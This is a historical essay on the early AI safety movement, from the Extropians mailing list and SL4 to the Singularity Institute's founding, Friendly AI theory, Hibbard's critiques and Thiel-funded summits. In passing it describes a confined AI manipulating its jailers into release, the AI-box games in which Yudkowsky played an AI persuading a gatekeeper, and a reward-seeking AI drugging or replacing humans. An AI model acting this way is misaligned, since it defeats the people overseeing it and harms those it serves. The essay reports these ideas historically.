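# The early organisations and communities of AI safety, from the 2000s to the 2010s

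## Before 2000: the transhumanist mailing lists

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Large companies and governments now employ people to do it, but in the 2000s only a few small groups were concerned with it. Their members mostly knew each other through the internet and argued that machines smarter than people could end humanity. The two best known were the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two supporters started in 2000, and LessWrong, a website for essays about reasoning that he opened in 2009. Yudkowsky, born in 1979, was a self-taught writer on AI with no academic post.

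He and several of the others had met in the 1990s on transhumanist mailing lists. Much of the later groups' vocabulary comes from those lists or from older writers the subscribers read.

### The ideas they started from

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits of lifespan, body and mind. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who joined the main transhumanist mailing list in 1995, traces the wish to exceed these limits to the Sumerian epic of Gilgamesh, in which a king seeks immortality. The transhumanists of the 1990s had particular technologies in mind: cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule), uploading (copying a mind into a computer) and AI.

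The argument about AI that mattered most to them came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. His argument doesn't establish how fast the explosion would happen. It could take days or centuries, depending on how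 much harder each improvement is than the one before.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, added a name and an argument about speed. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defines the Singularity as the point at which technology creates intelligence greater than human, and beyond which present ways of predicting the future stop working. It describes four ways to get there: computers that "wake up", networks that do, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued by analogy that it would be fast. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can run "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran the same simulations at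 much higher speeds would open a similar gap again. Vinge acknowledged that he could be wrong if single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed. In that case, the computers of 1992 might fall short of a brain by ten orders of magnitude, and hardware progress could level off before any computer "woke up".

Vinge listed human extinction as one possible result and doubted that it was the most frightening one. He considered the obvious precautions and rejected each. A confined machine that thought a million times faster than its jailers, he argued, would over some years of its own time come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than a machine without them, so competitors would build the machine without them. If a law banned such machines, somebody else would build them first. These arguments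 already contain much of the later case for worrying about AI. Vinge had much less to say about what anyone should do. He thought people could still set the initial conditions, but admitted that the right choice might not be clear.

Three more terms came into general use only after 2000. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine able to do the whole range of intellectual work that people do, as opposed to a program that only plays chess. By 2002 the phrase was in the planned title of a book for which Yudkowsky wrote a chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). On the list in 1998 he had written "human-equivalent AI". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, and Bostrom later argued for giving such risks priority over others. Machine ethics, a name academics adopted for a field in the mid-2000s,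 is the study of how to make machines act ethically. In 1993 Vinge's examples were still Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots and Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", under which you treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge added that most of his friends did not believe in the rule.

### The Extropians list

People who took such ideas seriously met mainly on the Extropians email list. It grew out of *Extropy*, a magazine that the philosopher Max More and his friend T. O. Morrow first published in 1988, in fifty copies. The list followed in 1991, a conference in 1994 and a website in 1996, which absorbed the magazine a year later, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), an essay by an AI researcher who knew several of the members. "Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy. The group defined it as a metaphor for attitudes such as perpetual progress,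 self-transformation and "practical optimism", held by people who want to overcome human limits through technology.

Reporters enjoyed writing about the Extropians. The Observer (1995) described the movement as a mixture of Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek, Nietzsche, chaos theory, comic books and cryonics, with T-shirts, a special handshake and a greeting, "Upward and Outward!" The Ottawa Citizen (1995) ran much the same article, which mentioned the word "cryocrastination" and the members' taste for new names, such as Max More for Max O'Connor.

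Most Extropians were libertarians. Goertzel thought the vast majority wanted to abolish all or nearly all government, and reported that under the official doctrine an Extropian could not be a socialist. He took no survey, but the archived messages fit his impression. For example, the signature under Yudkowsky's August 1999 message *Re: Singularity?* included the lines "Voting for Libertarians" and "Heading for Singularity".

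It bothered Goertzel that the members gave so little thought to anyone who might lose out. His main example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, a hero of the movement. When the writer Mark Dery asked Moravec in 1993 about the social consequences of advanced robots, he answered that these were largely irrelevant, since people were "going to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel acknowledged that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, and More himself imagined a benevolent superior being. Still, Moravec expected machines to replace humanity, as the later AI safety groups did, and he didn't mind, so the forecast alone clearly did not make people want to prevent it.

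Members of the list discussed a wide range of technologies they hoped for. The Extropy Institute's *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* has questions on uploading, nanotechnology, cryonics, "agoric computing" (running computers as markets) and when the Singularity would occur. The list was busy, and the archive's index for August 2000, *Extropians By Subject*, covers 1,633 messages. Its membership overlapped somewhat with the cypherpunks, who wanted to protect privacy through encryption. In June 1994, Wilson (1994) teased the cypherpunk Tim May in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23* that the Extropians had gone quiet since he left.

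The list's most serious discussion was probably the debate on Vinge's Singularity in September 1998. The economist Robin Hanson later selected fifteen posts from it, by eight people including Vinge, Yudkowsky and the novelist Damien Broderick (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Hal Finney, a programmer who later worked on Bitcoin, opened the selection by asking whether people could understand posthumans at all, or whether a posthuman would be as far beyond a person as a person is beyond some animal. Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing about the speed of an intelligence explosion ten years later.

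Tabarrok (2023) went through the list's archive for *A Double Feature on The Extropians* and was repeatedly surprised by how much of today's debate on AI and existential risk its members had already covered in 1996. He names Bostrom, Hanson, Yudkowsky, the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as prominent members. He also credits the group with a strong influence on the rationalist community (the people around LessWrong and related blogs) and on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of helping others that do the most good. Hanson's and Yudkowsky's involvement is easy to check because they posted constantly. The evidence for Minsky is thinner. Goertzel also lists him among the well-known names behind the Extropian movement, but that is a looser tie than writing to the list.

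Most accounts of the list's first five years cannot be checked against the original posts. At one time the list was open only to paying members, who were not allowed to copy posts to outsiders. A 1996 message, *History/archive of list*, points to a web archive that was online by that July. In June 1999, another member told Yudkowsky that nobody had kept the early posts, and in *Re: Nextropians* Yudkowsky (1999) compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999) replied under the same heading that the list was archived. But in 2006 Finney said that much of the early discussion had been lost because of a policy of "quasi-secrecy" (quoted in CryptoCoinsNews). The only sources for 1991 to mid-1996 are therefore members' fond memories, press articles and the odd forwarded message.

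### Future shock levels

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he wrote the earliest of his messages considered here. Someone had praised nanotechnology in a *Fortune* interview, and the Extropians had talked about inviting this person to join them. Nobody had done it, so Yudkowsky did. In Yudkowsky (1996), *Nanotechnology*, he wrote that actually doing something was apparently a foreign concept to the Extropians, and argued that human history would end in about 2025.

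Yudkowsky's proof assumed that computers double in power every eighteen months. He put the best computers at 10^12 operations a second and the human brain at 10^17. Closing that 100,000-fold gap would take about 16.6 doublings, or 25 years, so computers would match the brain in late 2021. After that the researchers would be computers too, and each doubling of their speed would halve the time needed for the next. The first doubling would take eighteen months, the second nine, the third four and a half, and the infinite series adds up to three years, so computing power would become infinite around 2025. In the same message, Yudkowsky called these arguments "totally implausible". He considered them too optimistic, because a dish of bacteria does not outgrow the world in four days, and too pessimistic, because bacteria can't think.

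He came to think that most people could not hear such a claim calmly, and made a scale out of it. The occasion was a thread about American politics. Another member was glad that Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House and a science-fiction author, was stepping down. Gingrich was the best that they could have hoped for, replied Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Gingrich, Moynihan step down*, since reading science fiction makes people more rational and harder to panic. He then ranked people by the ideas that they could contemplate "without flinching":

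- Level 0 he left undescribed. His example was a Congress that kept trying to censor the internet.
- Level 1 is virtual reality and *Wired* magazine: the ordinary technophile.
- Level 2 is medical immortality, travel between planets and alien cultures: the average science-fiction fan.
- Level 3 is nanotechnology, human-equivalent AI and uploading: the average Extropian.
- Level 4 is the Singularity, minds far beyond the human and the end of life as we know it: the "Singularitarians", his word for people who want to bring the Singularity about.

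If there was a Level 5, he wasn't sure he wanted to know about it.

The scale came with a rule that nobody can take in an idea more than one level above their own. Under this rule, one could explain medical immortality to a person who still worries about virtual reality, but uploading would only frighten them, even if they believed it. Yudkowsky gave no evidence for the rule beyond his own sense of how such conversations go. He insisted that the scale measured composure, not knowledge. By that standard, he had been too enthusiastic to be at Level 4 himself when he wrote his first essay on the Singularity.

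Other people used the scale as a ladder anyway. *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, a notice from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, called it a key tool of "memetic engineering" (the deliberate spreading of ideas), though it added that no level was the correct one. By October 2000, Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, was complaining that nearly everyone used the levels to describe what fascinates people. He put New Agers at around minus three, because pyramids still impressed them. A former Singularitarian, commenting on the later LessWrong post *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, made the more damaging point that being comfortable with a wild scenario is no reason to believe it. The commenter added that the people who think the higher levels more correct are the people already on them. Yudkowsky had put his own faction at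 the top level, and he soon named a new mailing list, SL4, after it.

### The Singularitarian list

By 1999 Yudkowsky wanted a separate mailing list for the Singularitarians. He announced it to the Extropians on 5 April, with the launch planned for 11 April. Yudkowsky (1999), *LIST: Singularitarians*, also described problems with the Extropians' existing list. At its height, he wrote, it was a group of extremely intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock", but there had been three repeated complaints: members seldom discussed practical matters, "what to do now"; none of the people talking had the resources to do anything; and there were too many poor posts.

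This is only one side of a quarrel, and the first complaint is Yudkowsky's own, from 1996. That complaint wasn't wholly fair. Goertzel describes one Extropian, Sasha Chislenko, who led a team building recommendation software at Firefly, a company that Microsoft later bought. But Yudkowsky meant work on the Singularity itself, which Singularitarians wanted to happen "as fast as possible".

His remedies closely followed the complaints. He would approve each member himself, looking for "time, brains, influence, or money". He thought brains were in oversupply, so he would relax the standards for "any random millionaire" who thought he might be interested. Most posts would be announcements, and a post could be boring or trivial but not both. A member could publish an article, someone could respond and the author could answer. After that, anyone with more to say would have to wait a week and write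 a counter-article of equal quality. Members would use a special tag when objecting that an earlier post contained an error of reasoning. No one could write that "Singularitarians believe" something unless a vote had shown at least 80% support for it.

Yudkowsky also barred members from discussing whether a future was desirable in principle, personal improvement, "philosophy, ethics, and morality", or any question that had no bearing on an immediate choice. They could cite an ethical principle briefly against a specific proposal, and they could argue normally about topics too sensitive for public discussion, so the rules would have allowed a warning about a dangerous project. But he sent the general question of whether the Singularity would be good for anyone back to the Extropians.

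Yudkowsky does not seem to have thought he was leaving out anything urgent. That August, a newcomer to the Extropians list asked what people meant by "surviving" the Singularity. Eugene Leitl answered that the times might get too interesting for monkeys to live through. "Untrue," Yudkowsky replied. He said that with a worldwide computer network, some openly published code for an AI able to rewrite itself, and a nanotechnology laboratory with poor security, it would be over before anyone had time to panic. He was partly joking, but he offered this as reassurance. According to Goertzel, discussion on the Singularitarian list led to the Singularity Institute, which initially aimed to build an AI of this kind.

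## 2000 to 2003: the Singularity Institute is founded and turns to safety

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) founded the Singularity Institute in Atlanta in July 2000, probably on the 27th. Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur who had met Yudkowsky on the Extropians list. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the Institute's present name, gives 27 July and lists all three founders. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a copy of the Institute's Wikipedia article that a blogger posted that November, gives 22 July and leaves out Sabine Atkins, but its references are less detailed.

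The same timeline entry quotes the charity's tax form, which gives its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way. The form is weak evidence that the founders had safety in mind from the first day, because charities file it after the year it covers, and the plan Yudkowsky had published in January 2000 was mostly about speed.

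### The Plan to Singularity

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set out how to create a greater-than-human intelligence by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He meant it as a programme rather than a forecast, and wrote that he intended to spend his life "making it real".

The dates reflected Yudkowsky's view that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology. He thought that AI was the best way to create the Singularity and that a war fought with nanotechnology was the most likely way for humanity to be wiped out. His guess at the deadline was 2010. He defined failure as any event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System, but added that a war with billions of deaths would "probably count as at least a partial failure".

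Yudkowsky wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and sets off Good's intelligence explosion by redesigning itself. He argued that a mind is too complex for any one team with a realistic budget to build, and took the Web as his model. A small group would write the core, called "Aicore", and an industry would build the rest. Aicore would be open source, meaning that anyone could read the code and submit improvements.

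Besides volunteers, he counted on companies, which he thought would adopt Aicore because it would help them write and debug software. People have a visual cortex for sight but no "codic cortex" for program code, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter working pixel by pixel. Information technology took half of all capital spending in the United States, and a large saving there would pay for a whole AI industry. Work on programs that understand code would also help to build a program that could rewrite its own code. As evidence that this could succeed, he cited Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, which he credited with doing things no person had done in fields from game-playing to chip design.

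Announcing the plan to the Extropians on 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, listed fourteen technological steps, which he had worked out backwards from the last. The main ones were:

- Flare Zero, a first version of a new programming language, and Aicore One, a toolkit for programs that reason about one domain at a time, such as chess or stock prices, but cannot alter their own design. Separate teams could build them at the same time.
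- Fuller versions of both, and a "planetary AI pool".
- A self-optimising compiler. A compiler turns a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, and this one would also improve itself. Yudkowsky recorded that he saw the path from Flare to such a compiler, and from there to the Singularity, before dawn on 28 April 1999.
- Elisson, the seed AI.
- "Transcendence".

Almost none of this existed. Yudkowsky had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he accused himself of "aggravated vaporware". He described Aicore One as "simply an idea".

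The plan was more detailed about money and politics. A charity would begin with one or two programmers and grow to a couple of dozen people once it had a major sponsor. In the long term, its main donors would be Silicon Valley millionaires. Yudkowsky hoped that the owners of supercomputers would believe in the project or "turn a blind eye" when it was time to run the final program. He wanted his readers to fight any regulation of AI and, if it passed, to evade it by moving to Australia or China, or by going underground with anonymous contributors and encrypted code. The AI would enhance itself until it could "decide what to do next", but none of the headings in the plan's long table of contents concerns the goals the AI should have.

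By September 2000 Yudkowsky had declared large parts of the plan obsolete. A private team would now develop the seed AI in three stages, with no industry and no open source. He attributed the change to better theory, which had made seed AI look cheaper to build, and did not mention danger.

Flare lasted a little longer. The Institute launched it as an open-source project on 23 July 2001, under Dmitriy Myshkin. According to *Yudkowsky*, the Institute quietly shelved it within a year because it had decided that inventing a new language for AI only reflected ignorance of the theory. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the official cancellation to 2003. Both could be right if work stopped well before the cancellation was announced.

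### The Singularitarian Principles

On the day he published the plan, Yudkowsky also published a statement of who counted as a Singularitarian. Only his April 2001 revision survives, so parts of it may not reflect what he thought in January 2000.

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating a greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable, "and who works to that end". The Singularity also had to come about by natural means, which he explained as pressing buttons rather than chanting spells. Religious people were welcome if they kept their beliefs out of the engineering, but he said anyone whose real aim was Armageddon should call themselves an "Armageddonist". Finally, a Singularitarian had to want the Singularity for everybody. This excluded anyone who hoped to be the first uploaded mind and leave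 the rest of humanity behind, but not someone who thought the Singularity would exterminate humanity, as long as they expected to die too.

Five further principles described the typical member without binding anyone:

- Apotheosis was the hope of endless growth for every human being.
- Solidarity was the belief that humanity's best chance of survival lay in reaching the Singularity as fast as possible.
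- Intelligence meant putting "That's stupid" ahead of any ideology.
- Independence meant having no leaders. If every other Singularitarian died in a trucking accident, the last one would carry on.
- Nonsuppression meant leaving other people's technologies alone.

Yudkowsky applied nonsuppression even to nanotechnology, which he opposed banning although he believed it would inevitably lead to "a planetwide and very short war". He argued that for everyone who thinks AI is the way forward and nanotechnology is fatal, somebody else thinks the reverse, and that if each side sabotages the other, less thoughtful people will end up in charge. He also argued that bans in the democracies would leave development to rogue states and terrorists, that a law against nanotechnology would become a precedent for a law against AI, and that people are too fallible to be sure which technologies they can do without.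 These arguments apply equally well to a dangerous AI, and Yudkowsky went on opposing regulation of AI after he had come to believe that it could kill everyone.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

His early confidence rested on the view, stated in the *Principles*, that intelligence is the essence of morality, because moral choice is decision and decision is thought. He argued that a Neanderthal could not have followed a modern ethical argument, and he was sure that he would have got everything wrong five years earlier. He thought people today were presumably missing arguments just as deep, which a far greater mind could find. On this view, nobody needed to give a superintelligence the right values, whereas nanotechnology could have no conscience at all. If a superintelligence broke humanity up "into spare atoms", perhaps it would be right, and people who understood the matter as well as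 it did would agree.

This reasoning combines three claims: that there is a true morality, that a superintelligence would find it and act on it, and that the result would be good for people. Yudkowsky's confidence in the third claim weakened first. In the April 2001 revision, he wrote that he had once been "sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still rated that "probably true", but he marked as "unknown" whether such ethics would look like kindness and love to a human being. He added that the invention of Friendly AI had made things more complicated. He also allowed that there might be no "ultimate good" to find, in which case he would choose the happy outcome for humanity.

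What he wrote next gave him grounds for doubting the second claim as well. Much of *Creating Friendly AI*, his long treatise of June 2001, attacks the habit of imagining AIs as people. Selfishness, he argued, is a product of human evolution, so an AI will not be selfish or rebel unless someone builds it to. He seems to have meant this as reassurance. But as *Yudkowsky* summarises the treatise, an AI would also lack empathy and even "philosophical contemplation" unless someone built them in. However clever it was, it would have no reason to look for the true morality unless someone had given it an inclination to think about ethics.

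By May 2003, Yudkowsky's account no longer included a mind that finds its own way to goodness. Writing to a critic, he warned that people might "brute-force" an AI with enormous computers and no real understanding, and so destroy the world by accident. They could fight over which values to give the AI, but it "would not hear what they thought they had said". He argued that a working theory would have to describe morality entirely in terms of things that physically exist, information reaching the AI's senses, and computations it knows how to perform.

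The timeline dates Yudkowsky's "naturalistic awakening", his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, to somewhere between 2000 and 2003. Documents from the time suggest a more gradual change than the phrase does. In April 2001 he still said that a Singularity certain to exterminate humanity might be a goal everyone could share, since dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age. *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice he wrote at about the same time, gave the charity's long-term purpose as directly implementing the Singularity, though the charity was also starting to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects".

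The turn to safety may have come as early as 2000. According to the timeline, the September 2000 version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky's technical paper on seed AI, covered how an AI could improve itself without departing from "human-aligned goals". But this is a summary in the vocabulary of a much later period, so it isn't strong evidence that the turn had come by then.

The Institute was concerned about an AI's goals by early 2001, and this concern grew over the next two years, but throughout that time the Institute intended to build an AI itself. Some reference works date its concern with the risks of AI to 2005, but Yudkowsky had already written in June 2001 that what was at stake in Friendly AI was "simply, the future of humanity". Nor had the Institute given up on building an AI by 2005. In November of that year its Wikipedia article still described it as tentatively planning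 to write one in C++ or Java, and its stated purpose did not change until 2007.

### Creating Friendly AI

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, from the time it can make plans in the real world onwards, however intelligent it becomes. Because it might pass the human level very quickly, he ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI being limited in intelligence or believing something false. Since he also assumed that nobody would be able to restrain it by force, the protection had to come from the AI's own goals.

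The obvious alternative was a set of fixed rules, such as Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. Yudkowsky admitted that an absolute ban on killing has a strong instinctive appeal, because any exception looks like a loophole. His counterexample was a doctor who gives a lethal injection to a dying patient who has asked for it with full understanding. He also imagined a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller there would find out which side is safer and send the cars to that side, without needing a rule about left or right.

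Yudkowsky tried to get this flexibility through the way he arranged the AI's goals. The AI's other goals serve a "supergoal", Friendliness, whose content isn't fixed. The AI learns that content from the programmers, treats what they have told it as possibly mistaken, and takes their intentions into account. It also examines the causes that produced its goals and judges which of those causes were valid, which he called "causal validity semantics". For example, if a programmer mistyped an instruction, the AI should trace the resulting goal back to the typing error and discard that goal. Yudkowsky wanted a perfect Friendly AI to do the right thing even if one programmer had the wrong idea of it, and a "truly perfect" one to do so even if all of them had.

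But then something other than the programmers has to decide what is right. In the treatise's definition, the AI would come to understand people well enough to separate what all humans share (the "panhuman" layer of the mind) from how they vary (the "gaussian" layer) and from individual personality. It would work towards "normative altruism" from the panhuman and gaussian layers.

Yudkowsky took up a sceptic's example of how this might go wrong. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it turns the whole Solar System into computers to do so, killing everyone. He pointed out that the example is frightening only because everyone, including the sceptic, knows at once that this is unfriendly. So people already have the necessary knowledge, and an AI that fully understood it might need no compromises in its design. I. J. Good, who had hoped for a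 docile machine, had offered even less of a mechanism. The difficulty is where to start, because an AI needs some idea of what counts as a mistake before it can correct any, and a faulty idea could prevent its own correction.

Goertzel called the treatise the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, and Drexler praised it too. Both already belonged to the same circles as Yudkowsky.

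### Bill Hibbard's criticism

The most persistent early critic was Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who agreed that superintelligent machines were coming and would be dangerous. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, had also rejected Asimov's laws, because laws are ambiguous and he did not like the thought of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed instead giving machines an emotion, unconditional love for all humans. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as the reward for their learning. He warned against maximising average happiness, because that might reward a machine for the deaths of unhappy people. He also expected the public to support regulation, as it does for household chemicals and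 cars.

Two years later he turned to the Institute. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, had four objections to the treatise and its companion guidelines:

- The Institute neglected politics. Yudkowsky trusted the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be the likeliest to handle the problem well. Hibbard answered that the corporations and governments that own the biggest computers would choose the values, and would choose profit and power unless a public movement forced regulation on them.
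- Terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" had no rigorous definition, so any builder could define them to suit itself.
- Only a superintelligence could work out the treatise's definition of Friendliness, and until then the AI would learn whatever its programmers liked.
- The theory of intelligence was incomplete, since it rested on Bayesian reasoning (updating beliefs by the rules of probability) and neglected learning from reward.

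Yudkowsky replied within a day. He conceded a good deal on the second and third points, calling the treatise "confessedly incomplete" and admitting that it was alarming not to have the full specification. He conceded nothing on politics, arguing that anyone able to build a Friendly AI could also give it values that fairly represent the species, so there was "nothing to fight over", and that anyone unable to build one would be committing suicide whatever values they chose. He thought Hibbard was picturing AIs as powerful tools that arrive gradually and follow instructions. He was concerned about an AI that improves itself so fast that the first one decides everything. Hibbard answered that he had never called the problem easy, and that without democratic regulation unsafe AI was "a sure thing". Goertzel joined the discussion and said he thought the key division between people like Hibbard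 and Yudkowsky was whether a single AI might take off suddenly or true AI would come gradually.

Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the odds. He said that no supporter of AI regulation had yet managed to do so. Hibbard answered that his case rested on how likely disaster was without regulation, not on having all the answers about how to regulate. He later wrote a draft at the Institute's request. The tone grew worse. Yudkowsky wrote that Congress could not understand how little it knew, and Hibbard compared the Institute's contempt for ordinary voters to that of the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s.

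The technical argument went better for Yudkowsky. He objected that a machine rewarded by signs of human happiness would be satisfied by drugging people, or by "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would appear to work until it was strong enough to replace the humans. Hibbard thought this confused an intelligent mind with a crude reflex, since an intelligent machine would learn that happiness involves family, freedom and useful work. Yudkowsky later made the same point with the example of molecular smiley faces. In *Magical Categories*, he quoted Hibbard's protest that a superintelligence would recognise faces better than any human and would not be fooled. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that Yudkowsky had confused learning from reward in general with one particular algorithm.

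But being able to tell a mannequin from a person doesn't make a machine prefer the person if both earn the same reward. Hibbard (2012) eventually conceded something close to this in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, acknowledging that his AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face example, but said that the dispute over it no longer mattered. The error he admitted closely resembles the example of drugs that Yudkowsky had mentioned in 2003, although Hibbard credited the point to two other researchers.

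Hibbard's political criticism has held up better. Companies with billions of dollars' worth of computers do build the most capable systems, and the Institute had no real answer to what would make them behave well. In 2004 Yudkowsky replaced the treatise's theory with one later known as coherent extrapolated volition. Hibbard agreed in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that the undefined terms were gone, but complained that the politics was still missing. The quarrel eventually ended. Hibbard records in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his list of writings, that a 2012 paper of his won the Institute's prize for AGI safety and that he became one of its research associates that December.

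### The SL4 list

Hibbard posted his messages on SL4, Yudkowsky's mailing list. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the list's first message to 6 February 2000. Subscribers discussed superintelligent AI, existential risk and transhumanism. The Institute also used the list for announcements. In April 2003, for instance, Yudkowsky told subscribers that the Institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he was planning a book on rationality to attract talent.

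The rules were looser than those of the earlier Singularitarian list, but they had the same purpose. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, an invitation to an online chat, Yudkowsky (2002) described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, where advanced topics were preferred to "rehashing the basics". He warned that he might moderate the chat as well. He was still on good terms with the Extropians, whose institute lent the server. Critics could still post on SL4, as Hibbard's long threads show, but Hibbard also had to argue over vocabulary. In December 2002 a defender of Yudkowsky's designs objected to Hibbard calling a superintelligence a "machine" at all.

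In 2002 Yudkowsky twice played an AI trying to talk a human "gatekeeper" into releasing it. The players announced that he had succeeded but kept the conversations secret, even from subscribers.

SL4 had its best years before 2006, when Yudkowsky began writing for the blog Overcoming Bias. Former subscribers remember good discussions, but also much repetition from people who never learned the basics. Reading and commenting on a blog was also easier than joining a mailing list, and at least one writer chose the blog for that reason. In March 2011 a subscriber suggested formally closing SL4 and preserving its archive. Few people answered, and they did not agree. He then worked out that LessWrong was about a thousand times as active, and unsubscribed after weeks in which the only new messages on SL4 were spam.

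## 2004 to 2008: donors, conferences and a university centre

Yudkowsky's search for an executive director took nearly a year. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the announcement of Tyler Emerson's appointment to March 2004. In April, Michael Anissimov, until then a volunteer, became advocacy director. According to the April 2011 version of Wikipedia's article *Singularity Institute*, he had given a talk at a transhumanist conference at Yale in 2003. In its early years, the Institute had operated mainly over the internet and relied on donations from transhumanists and futurists.

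Much of the Institute's next work was publicity. In July 2004, two days before the film *I, Robot* opened, it launched AsimovLaws.com, a website about the morality of AI that took the film as its starting point. Asimov's laws were easy to criticise, since even Yudkowsky and Hibbard agreed that they wouldn't work. The Institute also sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference in 2004 and 2005, the second of which was in Caracas. In 2005 it gave presentations at Stanford University, at a life-extension conference and at the Terasem Foundation, which promotes the preservation of minds by technology. Except at Stanford, these audiences needed little persuading about the future of technology.

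The Institute was short of money. A "Fellowship Challenge Grant" brought in $35,000 between July and October 2004. In February 2005 the Institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, home to the millionaires Yudkowsky had hoped would donate. One of them had become a donor by the end of the year.

### Peter Thiel's money

Peter Thiel had co-founded PayPal, ran the hedge fund Clarium Capital and was an early investor in Facebook. On 20 December 2005 the Institute opened a fundraising drive in which he matched other donors' gifts up to $100,000. Those gifts reached the limit by 19 February 2006, so the drive raised $200,000, nearly six times as much as the 2004 drive. Thiel joined the Institute's advisory board six days before the drive closed. The Institute said it would use the money to hire full-time staff, add a research fellow and organise a conference at Stanford.

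A larger drive in 2007 aimed to raise $400,000 in matched gifts. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* credits Thiel with half of the matching money, which is probably right. *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, credited all of it to him, but the announcement it quoted thanked "matching fund donors" in the plural. The Live Forever Club profile puts the Thiel Foundation's total gifts to the Institute at more than $1,627,000. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and by then the best-known popular writer on the Singularity, joined the board of directors around the time of the 2007 drive.

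Fear of AI does not seem to have been Thiel's main reason for giving. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine article about the AI company DeepMind, he said in a 2009 talk that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity taking too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. The biography in Cato Unbound's *Peter Thiel* describes the Institute as a charity that "promotes the development of artificial intelligence" and does not mention safety. The biography also lists the Seasteading Institute, which dates from 2008, so it was written after the first Institute's early years.

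By then, Yudkowsky had turned from speeding up AI to making it safe, while his most important donor was publicly worried about delay. Someone could, however, want AI soon and still pay for research on making it safe.

### The Singularity Summits

The conference at Stanford became an annual event, the Singularity Summit. The Institute ran it until December 2012, when it sold the series to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley training organisation.

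| Date | Place |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford University |
| 8–9 September 2007 | Palace of Fine Arts Theatre, San Francisco |
| 25 October 2008 | Montgomery Theater, San Jose |
| 3–4 October 2009 | 92nd Street Y, New York |
| 14–15 August 2010 | Hyatt Regency, San Francisco |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York |
| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco |

Wikipedia gives an attendance of 1,300 for the first Summit, though without a clear source. Even half that number would have been a very large audience for an organisation that had recently existed mostly on mailing lists. Two Stanford programmes, Kurzweil's website and Thiel co-sponsored the event, which Thiel also moderated. The $200,000 from the matching drive also had to pay for staff, so the Institute itself probably spent much less than that on the event.

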